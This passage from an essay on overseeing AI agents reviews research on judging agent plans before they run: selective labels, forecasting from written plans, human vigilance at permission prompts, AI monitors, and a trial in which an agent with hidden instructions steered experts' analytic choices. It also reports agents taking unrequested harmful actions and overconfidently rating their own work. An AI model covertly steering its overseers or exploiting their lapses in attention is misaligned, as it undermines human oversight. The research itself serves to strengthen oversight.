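The research project meets almost none of the premises. A project might find no battery material but produce a useful method, or find a material that proves worthless two years later, so the overseer can't reduce the result to a short list of outcomes. The agent will also change its plan as results come in, so the plan that eventually runs will differ from the one the overseer judged. According to Recht, Meehl thought expert judgement was indispensable for open-ended questions. That may be true in the sense that no formula is available, but it doesn't make the experts accurate. The feedback they get on such projects is slow and ambiguous, and they rarely see the same kind of project twice.

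Approving a plan like this at the start gives an overseer little assurance. It makes more sense to limit what the agent can spend and reach, and to review the work again as it becomes more concrete. Many of the individual steps will be routine pushes or file operations, for which good records exist. However, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* that scoring actions one at a time is sometimes wrong, because a dozen clicks can each look useless and still be necessary together. Similarly, a series of steps that each look harmless can add up to harm.

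### Blocked plans have no outcomes

The premise about observed outcomes is doubtful even for routine plans, because when an overseer blocks a plan, nobody learns what it would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives this gap its name, since the decisions being evaluated also determine which outcomes, or labels, exist. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), it arises because only patients whom doctors select for a definitive test get a confirmed diagnosis.

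The team with 1,000 recorded deletions had let all of them run. Suppose it now blocks every deletion with two or three warning signs. It will then see outcomes only for the other deletions, of which under 2% do harm. If a better version of the agent makes deletions with two signs safe, the team will never find out. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem for any AI gate that learns from the actions it allows. When the gate gives an action a low score, the action doesn't run, so there is no outcome to correct the score.

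A team can use its log to test a stricter rule but not a more lenient one, because the log contains outcomes only for plans that the overseer allowed. The team can see whether blocking one of those plans would have helped, but it can't see what would have happened if a blocked plan had run. RADAR partly avoids this problem because it passes the changes it declines to human reviewers, who may still let them in.

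Experts who learn from their own decisions have the same problem. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. An overseer's decisions to block plans can seem just as successful, because blocked plans do no harm.

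Researchers have studied selective labels most closely in bail decisions. American judges decide whether to jail or release each defendant before trial, partly by predicting what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) examined whether an algorithm could predict this better, but they had outcomes only for released defendants. They couldn't assume that jailed defendants with similar files would have behaved the same way, because a judge may have noticed something in court that the file left out.

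*The Selective Labels Problem* gets around this with a method it calls *contraction*, which relies on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random and on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose, in plan review, that two overseers each receive 1,000 plans at random. The lenient one allows 950, of which 19 do harm, and the strict one allows 900, of which 14 do harm. The outcomes of the lenient overseer's 950 plans are all known, and the rule is used to block the 50 it rates riskiest. That leaves 900, the same number that the strict overseer allowed. If fewer than 14 of them did harm, the rule chose its extra blocks better than the strict overseer did. The comparison doesn't require guessing what any blocked plan would have done.

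In a policy simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They also checked whether it did well only because it ignored other things judges care about. Crime fell in every category, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. These results are strong, but they come from simulated decisions, not from courts that used the algorithm.

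Real judges may respond to a recommendation for reasons other than its accuracy. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases. She suggests that the recommendations shielded judges from blame if a released defendant was arrested again for a violent crime. That mistake is much easier to notice than jailing someone who would have done nothing wrong. Overseers of agents face similar incentives when allowing a harmful plan draws more attention than blocking a harmless one.

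The bail method will often be unavailable for agent plans. It needs several overseers of different strictness and near-random assignment of plans to them, but a company may send every plan to one monitor with one threshold. It also can't help with a type of plan that every overseer blocks. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on this problem even when the data include everything relevant. If the overseer saw facts that the data lack, the best available estimate may be a range, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows for some ways of scoring errors. Old outcomes are even less informative when agents adapt to their reviewer. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this adaptation together with missing outcomes.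 Without some other way to obtain the missing outcomes, a team can't know its rule's false-alarm rate.

### Rare, severe harm

Average performance is a reasonable standard for routine pushes because there are many of them and engineers can revert most of the bad ones. It is much less reasonable for a plan that could destroy a company's only copy of its customer records, because the company may not survive long enough to benefit from later good decisions.

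Recht's proof can account for severity by giving a miss a larger penalty. If allowing a harmful plan is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the overseer should block any plan with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. It is hard to tell which plans those are. If the chance of harm is h, the probability that n plans in a row do no harm is (1 − h)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when h is about 3/n. So a team needs roughly 30,000 similar plans without a harmful one before it can be reasonably sure that the chance is below 1 in 10,000. Meta might collect that many routine code changes, but no company will carry out 30,000 similar migrations of its customer database.

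Comparisons between overseers also become unstable. Suppose a reviewer and a rule each judge the same 10,000 plans, one of which is disastrous. Each harmless plan blocked counts as 1 penalty point, and missing the disaster counts as 10,000. The reviewer blocks the disastrous plan and 500 harmless ones, for a total of 500 points. The rule blocks only 100 harmless plans but misses the disaster, for a total of 10,100. Without the disastrous plan, the rule would have had the lower total, 100 points to 500. Because a single plan decides which overseer looks better, their average scores are weak evidence of which one is better.

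This doesn't show that the reviewer's judgment is reliable. When experts told Meehl that a particular case was different, he replied that somebody should count how often such hunches were right. When harm is this rare, there are too few cases to do that count or to give the reviewer useful practice.

Wang and colleagues use a formula that penalizes an action for its delay, its expense and its use of the model's limited context, then adds a separate penalty multiplied by the probability that the action causes irreversible side effects. The separate penalty stops a long run of quick, inexpensive successes from hiding the danger, but somebody still has to supply the probability.

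The alternative is to judge an action by the damage it could do, however rarely it has done any before. Similarly, Meta excludes code covered by financial-reporting law from RADAR's automatic approvals and has a human review it, even when a change has a very low risk score. This is cautious, but it is based on how much is at stake, not on evidence that the human will catch more of the rare disasters.

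## How far results can be foreseen from a written plan

An overseer judging a plan before it runs has only the text and whatever they can look up. If the text contains little information about the result, experts, AI monitors and formulas will all forecast badly from it, and choosing between them matters less. Researchers have tested this by collecting forecasts based on written proposals, carrying out the proposals and comparing the forecasts with the results. In nearly all of these studies, the forecasts were about whether a plan would succeed, not whether it would do damage.

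### Research ideas before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. Each researcher was randomly assigned one idea within their preferred topics, without being told its source, and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. The finished projects were scored by 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas. Experts from a similar pool had scored the same ideas in an earlier study, before anyone tried them.

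Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers expected the AI ideas to work better, giving them 6.00 out of 10 for effectiveness, compared with 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. The AI ideas' larger fall is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003), and they also fell significantly further on novelty, excitement and overall quality. It is less certain that the human ideas were better in the end. The final difference in effectiveness is statistically significant if all 181 reviews count separately, but several reviews of one project aren't independent evidence. If each idea counts once, the difference is not significant (p = 0.27).

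The human ideas had almost exactly the same average score before and after the work, so reviewers judged their general level correctly but could hardly tell which ideas would work. The correlation between an idea's effectiveness scores before and after the work was only .02 for human ideas and .17 for AI ideas. These estimates are rough, since with so few ideas the true correlation could be about .4 in either group, and noise in the scores would also lower the measured correlations.

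Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that the method would succeed and judged how interesting that would be. One wrote "This is pretty hard to predict" and made their approval depend on the results. Reviewers who judged the finished work could see the results, and they also noticed faults that earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements. A careful reader could have caught some of these problems in advance without predicting any results, for example by checking whether the dataset that one AI idea called for existed. It didn't.

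The researchers also changed the plans slightly after reviewers scored them, making about three changes per project, all to details such as the choice of dataset or model. Six AI ideas originally included recruiting people to rate the outputs, and the researchers replaced this with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the main result.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

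In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts which of two ideas for the same goal had performed better on most of the benchmarks. This question has a definite answer, whereas ratings out of ten partly reflect taste. The ideas came from published papers, with the results removed. Twenty-five experts worked in groups of five on topics they knew, spending about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. Even the best expert on each topic, picked after the answers were known, reached only 60% accuracy.

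Wen and colleagues got better results from an AI system, a version of GPT-4.1 that they trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and allowed to search older papers. It was right on 29 of the same 45 pairs (64.4%) and on 77% of the full set of 1,585. A lead of seven pairs out of 45 could be due to chance, but the larger test leaves little doubt that the text contained useful information. The system was also right on 21 of 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and an existing method. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is encouraging but weak.

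Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which the paper treats as no better than guessing. This slightly understates the model's performance, because it saw each pair of ideas in both orders and inconsistent answers counted as wrong. Guessing independently each time would have scored 25%.

The trained system makes statistical predictions, but from a full description instead of three or four cues. It learned from thousands of outcomes how much weight to give each feature of the text. Training it to write out its reasoning before answering removed the benefit and left it at 48%.

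Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result from a much smaller model. After training on past comparisons, it chose correctly in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, again under a rule where random guessing would score 25%. It was right on 71% of the pairs with the closest results and about 85% of the others, so the text was more informative about large differences than small ones.

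The skill did not transfer well to other fields. The training pairs all concerned language processing, and the model's accuracy fell to 46%, the same as GPT-5's, on pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. Other versions of the model reached at most 49%. One of the best versions also gave poor reasons, for instance that an idea was "more recent" when neither description contained a date. An overseer using such a model would need to train it on outcomes of plans like the ones it will judge, and couldn't rely on its explanations to check its judgments.

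Language models have also had mixed success at forecasting results in other sciences. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) cites work in which models forecast natural-science results with limited accuracy and poorly calibrated confidence. In social science, their forecasts correlated substantially with measured experimental effects but systematically overestimated the size of those effects.

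### What the author of a plan knows

An agent that has read the code and searched the literature might know more about its plan's prospects than an overseer who reads only the plan. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested this with six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model read seven new research papers and proposed small follow-up experiments, 415 in all. For each experiment, the model set a threshold in advance and gave the probability that the result would pass it. Another AI agent then attempted every experiment, including those the proposer had ranked last, so the results were not limited to experiments someone had approved.

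The proposers' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192, where lower is better. A baseline that gave every experiment the pass rate observed on the other papers scored 0.240, so the agents had some foresight. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the original paper and the written proposals, forecast about as well. The difference was 0.006, and its 95% confidence interval included zero, so the proposers' own research had not measurably improved their forecasts. Averaging the forecasts of all six models as outside readers gave the best score, 0.179.

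This is fairly good news for overseers because it suggests that a detailed proposal can convey most of what its author knows about the outcome. Kanke points out that the design may have helped, since each proposal had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out. The proposers also had no reason to hide anything.

Including the agent's argument for its plan may not make forecasts of the results more accurate. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had models forecast the effects of planned changes to machine-learning experiments, with and without the agent's explanation of why the change should work. The explanations brought no confirmed gain in accuracy. In experiments on predicting whether chemicals are toxic, they reduced the disagreement between repeated forecasts by 64.5% but left the average error almost unchanged. When a smaller model made the forecasts, the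 explanations increased its error by about 11%.

An overseer who reads a persuasive rationale could therefore become more consistent without becoming more accurate. The forecasters could use a good explanation when they had one. In a separate check, researchers supplied a mechanism they knew to be correct, and the forecasters' accuracy improved.

A small trial can provide information that a written plan lacks. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, gave a research agent a model that chose which candidate experiments to run. When the model chose by reading the plans, the code and earlier results, the agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711. When the model could also run small pilot experiments, the score rose to 0.729. An overseer can sometimes use a trial in the same way, for example by having an agent try a database migration on a copy, but an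 email to a customer can't be tested like this before it is sent.

### Business plans

Business plans are long, and they can fail for many reasons outside the author's control. The largest test of predicting results from them comes from YouWiN!, a Nigerian government competition that awarded 1,200 entrepreneurs grants averaging almost $50,000. The plans averaged 13,000 words plus financial spreadsheets. Twenty judges who knew the local business environment trained on sample plans, then spent 30 to 45 minutes on each plan and scored it on ten criteria. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone compared the scores with how more than 2,000 of the businesses had fared three years later.

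The study largely avoids the problem of missing outcomes for rejected plans, because it has outcomes for losers as well as winners and the organisers chose 720 of the winners by lottery. Among the losers, the judges' scores did not predict survival, employment, sales or profits. Winners with higher scores had slightly more employees, but this link was no longer significant after accounting for grant size.

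McKenzie and Sansone also tried simple models built by economists and machine-learning models that could choose from 566 facts about each applicant. They tested every method on losing firms that they had not used to fit it:

| Method | Correct about survival |
|---|---|
| Predict that every firm survives | 58.8% |
| Judges' scores | No better than 58.8% |
| Reasoning test alone | 67.1% |
| Two economists' models | 63.9% and 67.1% |
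| Machine learning | 60.2% to 66.2% |

The reasoning test, a set of 12 visual puzzles, predicted results as well as anything else did. But the comparison is a little unfair to the judges, who didn't have the scores because researchers gave the test in later surveys. The judges also didn't know applicants' age or sex, both of which helped the models. The models still did better than the judges when McKenzie and Sansone removed age and sex.

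Experienced judges couldn't extract much from the text of the plans, but the text may still have been informative, since none of the study's models used it. A model trained on the outcomes of thousands of business plans might extract more, as the trained models did with research ideas.

The judges' mark for "ability to manage" did predict all four outcomes among the losers, though not among the winners. Their mark for a plan's overall promise did not predict success in either group. Similarly, in the earlier study of pathologists, ratings of individual features predicted survival better than overall ratings did.

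All these plans had passed a first screening and came from the top quarter of applicants. Judges may be better at recognising hopeless ideas than at ranking reasonable ones, though even the plans with very low scores did no worse than the rest. In a smaller competition in Ghana, which McKenzie and Sansone also discuss, judges' scores had some predictive power. In Nigeria, every method did poorly at identifying the most successful firms. The tenth of firms that judges scored highest included 13% to 16% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth. The tenth that the models rated highest typically included about 20%, and a tenth picked at random would include 10%.

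### Estimates before, during and after a task

Coding tasks give quicker and clearer results, because automated tests show whether the agent's work passes. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three now-superseded models on 100 difficult tasks. Another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success at several points. Before the work started, this copy could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run anything. Afterwards, it could also read the agent's finished code changes but still couldn't run the tests.

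The table shows the average estimates, with discrimination between successes and failures in brackets (0.50 is no better than guessing).

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | After, when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

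Gemini succeeded on 22% of the tasks but put its chances at 77% even after reading its own finished work. All three models would have done better by giving their usual success rate for every task. That would have produced Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, compared with 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34 for the estimates they made beforehand. This degree of overconfidence isn't universal, since the agents in *rTaste* beat a base rate and two of the six were underconfident. Training a model's confidence on real outcomes may reduce overconfidence.

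Seeing the work in progress didn't reliably improve predictions. As the work progressed, Gemini got better at telling which tasks would be solved, but Claude got worse. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and it fell slightly more on the tasks that Claude went on to solve.

The estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures better than those made after it, even though the later reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewer has to think about how hard the task is when there is no patch to read, but is swayed by how plausible a patch looks once there is one. In one task involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the early estimate was 45% because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after reading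 a sensible-looking patch, but the patch failed.

Results from the bug-finding instruction partly support this explanation. Asking the reviewer to look for faults helped Gemini and Claude distinguish good patches from bad ones, but it only made GPT more pessimistic about both. The evidence is thin, because none of the differences between early and late estimates is statistically significant. All three models show the same pattern, but they worked on the same 100 tasks, so their results are not independent.

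*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found the opposite for agents that act in an environment. For all eight models, assessments after the task were more accurate than forecasts before it, though still generally too optimistic. The results probably differ because these agents could observe the effects of their actions, while Kaddour's reviewers only had more text to read.

A written plan, like the patch, gives the overseer plausible detail without any results. Kaddour and colleagues did not test written plans, and their early estimates came from the task alone. Still, before reading the agent's plan, an overseer could reasonably write down how often tasks of this kind fail.

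### Success and harm

None of these studies measured harm. Kaddour and colleagues come closest, because a faulty patch can break a working program if a reviewer approves it, but their tests recorded only whether a patch passed. The studies of research ideas and business plans are even less informative about harm, since a disappointing experiment or a failed shop mostly wastes time and money.

A plan can also achieve its goal and still do harm. The tidy-up described earlier removed the unwanted files, but it also deleted the only copy of some credentials. Being sure that a plan will work therefore doesn't show that it is safe, and a plan that is likely to fail may be harmless.

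Harm could be easier to foresee than success. If a plan has 20 steps and each has an independent 97% chance of working, the whole plan has only a 54% chance of working. But a single step can be enough to cause harm, and that step may be visible in the text. An overseer who sees a command to erase a live database doesn't need to forecast whether the other 19 steps will work. Confirming that a plan is safe is harder, because the overseer has to check every step, and harm may depend on something the plan doesn't mention, like the billing program in the migration example.

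Overseers would have to be much better at recognising harm than these forecasters were at recognising failure. Suppose a monitor ranked harmful plans above harmless ones with a discrimination of 0.64, the highest figure in the table of coding results above, and its scores for the two groups followed bell curves of equal width. To stop 80% of the harmful plans, it would have to block about 63% of the harmless ones. If 3 plans in 100 were harmful, it would block roughly 61 harmless plans to stop two or three harmful ones.

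## How well people catch bad plans and dangerous actions

An overseer can miss a harmful step even when it is visible in the text. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people spot a dangerous command among routine ones.

### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested its own monitor on the same commands.

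| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the monitor blocked 89%. Willison points out that the monitor would still have let 11% through.

Blocking every command that either the monitor or a tester rejected would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the monitor stopped alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the monitor missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If they had caught both groups at the same rate, they would have caught about 16 of the monitor's 116 misses instead of 6. The commands that the monitor missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which makes a person less useful as a second check.

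The setting may have made the testers look worse than they are. They had no stake in the code, and a developer might read more carefully when a mistake could destroy their own work. Approving a destructive command in a disposable workspace also isn't clearly foolish, since the workspace contains nothing anyone needs.

Anthropic also didn't publish a false-alarm rate for the testers or the monitor in this trial. A reviewer who blocked every command would have scored 100%. The monitor's lead is probably too large to come from a stricter threshold alone, because few people would keep using a monitor that blocked most harmless commands. But the trial doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the monitor being better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones.

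The closest substitute for the testers' false-alarm rate is the 3% of permission prompts that people reject in ordinary use. If the testers rejected harmless commands at that rate, they were four or five times as likely to reject a dangerous command as a harmless one. With bell-curve scores like those in the previous section, their discrimination would be about 0.71. This guess is rough because it combines two different groups of people, but it suggests that the testers were not clicking entirely at random.

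Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions that used the monitor, 2.4% did. These users had real work at risk, which partly answers the objection about stakes. But they chose whether to use the monitor, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also don't show how common harm is in sessions that weren't flagged.

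Many users no longer review commands at all. By June 2026, nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

### Looking for something rare

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time. The monitor's rate stayed the same throughout.

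Psychologists have found a similar drop when people search images for rare targets. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

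Older research on vigilance supports the same conclusion, but its tasks are less like plan review. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains, people in those experiments watched for signals that appeared only briefly, whereas a medical image stays in view until the examiner moves on. A permission prompt also stays on screen until someone answers it, so a person who approves a dangerous command has had as much time to read it as they wanted.

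Part of the explanation is that viewers become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, so they make fewer false alarms but miss more targets. They also decide faster that nothing is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes this pattern and adds that viewers look at fewer of the objects in each image.

Anthropic's testers may have become worse at recognising danger or merely less willing to object, and nobody can tell which without the false-alarm rates. A reviewer with a discrimination of 0.71 could go from catching 17% of dangerous commands to catching 5% just by raising the threshold for objecting, and false alarms would fall from about 4% to under 1%. The early and late figures may also differ because they come from different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Unless the command's timing was random,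 the late group may have included more people who click through prompts quickly.

Fatigue and rarity can't explain most of the misses. Even early in a session, testers let through 83% of the dangerous commands, far more than the 30% that Wolfe's participants missed in the hardest condition. Wolfe's participants knew what they were looking for, whereas the testers were trying to finish a coding job and had to work out what a command would do before they could see that it was dangerous. Sending people fewer prompts might bring the catch rate back up to the early-session 17%, which is still poor.

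Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people miss mistakes partly because the design of current agents leaves users to check for them with almost no effective way to do so. They also warn that long use of automated systems weakens the skills that checking requires.

Research has found few easy ways to help people spot rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly. It also increased false alarms. The equivalent in plan review would be to plant dangerous test commands among the real ones and tell overseers which they had missed, but overseers would also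 block more harmless commands.

### What a rejection rate can't tell you

Anthropic takes the higher rejection rate for plans, 39% against 3% for single actions, as a sign that users look at plans more critically. That may be true, but a rejection rate mixes correct rejections with false alarms:

rejection rate = base rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

The share of commands a user rejects doesn't show how many dangerous ones they miss. Suppose a user is asked to approve 1,000 commands, 5 of them dangerous, and rejects 30. The user might have caught all five and blocked 25 harmless commands, or missed all five and blocked 30 harmless ones. The rejection rate is 3% in both cases, but the miss rate is 0% in the first and 100% in the second. If none of the commands were dangerous, all 30 rejections would be mistakes.

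The 39% is even harder to interpret because users also reject plans over preferences. In separate research on coding sessions, Anthropic found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and how to approach it, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out. So users often have an opinion about a plan before reading it, but seldom have one about the exact command.

### Flawed plans that look right

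To measure how accurately people judge plans, researchers need to know which plans are flawed. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people recruited online six everyday tasks in a simulation, with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model much weaker than today's. The agent's plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. About half the participants could rewrite, add, delete or split steps in the plan, and the rest had to accept it as written. About half of each group could check and correct individual actions as the agent carried them out. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

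In the table, the figures for distrust and correct results come from the 63 people who could neither edit plans nor correct actions. He and colleagues rated the quality of each plan from 1 to 5, and the last column shows the average ratings for the two groups that could edit plans.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | Distrusted the plan | Correct result | Quality as written | Quality after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
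| Two currency trades | Both trades in one step | 11% | 0% | 2 | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Credit card payment | No step to find the full card number | 21% | 78% | 3 | 2.9 and 2.9 |
| TV repair booking | Extra step that matches no available action | 10% | 44% | 3 | 2.7 and 2.9 |
| Weekday alarms | None | 6% | 95% | 5 | 4.3 and 4.8 |
| Return flight | None | 13% | 98% | 5 | 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | None | 19% | 6% | 5 | 4.7 and 4.6 |

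People who had to accept the plans as written distrusted about 13% of both the flawed and the correct ones, so they could not tell which plans had flaws. They were hardly better at predicting results. The two plans that nearly always failed, for the currency trades and the trip to Japan, were distrusted by 11% and 19% of people, compared with 6% and 13% for the two that nearly always worked.

Letting people edit the plans lowered their average quality slightly, from 3.8 to 3.6 in one group and 3.7 in the other. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. All three plans that were correct to begin with got worse. For the weekday alarms, the agent got the right result 95% and 89% of the time in the two groups without editing, but only 75% and 82% in the groups with it. Editing did help with the currency trades. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it never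 made the second trade under the original plan. Some participants fixed this by splitting the step, but only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit got both trades done.

Editing also took more mental effort and left people less confident in the plans, but didn't make them better at judging which ones to trust. He et al. suspect the plans were too plausible. They were neatly structured and covered most of what the task required, so readers saw little reason to object. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

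These figures probably exaggerate how badly an experienced overseer would do. The flaw in the currency plan broke a rule of the researchers' own system, which participants had learned in a short tutorial, and a sensible person could easily miss it. Specialists may also read an agent's work differently. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an agent to work on a data-science hiring test. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, although they finished less of the test. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that checking takes both knowledge and time.

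Even a perfect reviewer of plans would have missed many of the failures. The agent's plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but when carrying it out, the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct individual actions raised the success rate on that task from 6% to about 23%. Across the study, the agent produced a wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where its plan had the top rating.

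### When neither option is wrong

A plan can also contain choices between two reasonable options, such as two sound statistical methods. An overseer who approves either option isn't wrong in the way a tester was wrong to approve a dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the expert makes these decisions and the agent carries them out.

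Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. They asked 50 analysts to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and to recommend whether to expand or end the programme. The analysts all had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a policy or treatment. Each worked with Claude Code for about an hour.

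*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four choices in the analysis. An analyst could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and could compare how farms changed over time or adjust for differences between farms. They could also assess every member or only the farms enrolled in the programme, and count each farm equally or give more weight to larger producers. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4%. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to a report on the trial, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (新智元, 2026).

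For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. To see what this means, suppose that the agent's preference settles a share *f* of the choices, and that analysts make the rest by themselves and agree with the agent half the time. Then

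f + (1 − f) / 2 = 0.86

so *f* is 0.72. On these assumptions, a coin flip settled almost three-quarters of the choices. Herdağdelen and colleagues' own estimate of the effect is also 72 percentage points.

The trial measured whether the result depended on the analyst at all. The 72% is not an error rate, because neither option was wrong, and research on overreliance normally counts how often people accept wrong advice. A second opinion adds something only if the second person might have reached a different conclusion, and for most of these choices the analyst's approval did little more than repeat the agent's view.

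The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference shifted the recommendation by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the preferences it was randomly assigned for the earlier choices did much to determine the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. An overseer who thinks hard only about the conclusion may be too late, because the earlier steps have already largely settled it.

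The analysts' accounts gave little sign of this. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An organisation therefore can't find out just by asking its overseers whether they judged a plan independently.

Following the agent may have been reasonable. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. That comparison is weak because only 11 people worked without the agent, and they chose to do so themselves. Still, an analyst loses very little in a single project by accepting a competent assistant's preference between options that seem about equally good.

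Relying on an agent becomes a problem when many people rely on the same one. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that an agent with no instructions to favour anything chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A hundred analysts using it could therefore reach the same conclusion and seem to confirm one another, when most of their agreement would come from one model. Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings in Goldberg's study improved accuracy because their mistakes differed, a benefit that overseers can't provide if they have all taken their view from the same agent.

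The trial probably overstates how much an ordinary agent sways people, because its agent was instructed to argue for one side. The trial also used a single task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had two years or less of analysis experience, though more experienced analysts were not reliably harder to influence.

People also follow advice to choose an option that is worse. Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people AI advisers for financial and emotional decisions, as summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Advisers that secretly aimed to promote an inferior option multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight. At least three-quarters of the people who used these advisers still called them helpful.

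Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could make the best case for each option, or ask for the user's opinion before giving their own. In the trial, the agent stated its preference first on 77% of the choices, often before the analyst had formed any view. An overseer can similarly write down a judgement before reading the agent's argument, but this may not be enough. When the agent disagreed with an analyst who had already taken a side, the analyst switched to the agent's side 60% of the time.

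## How well AI monitors judge actions before they run

An agent's argument can sway a person who reads it, but designers can withhold it from an AI monitor. Anthropic did this in auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a monitor approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The company's March 2026 description of auto mode is detailed enough to trace a single action through the system.

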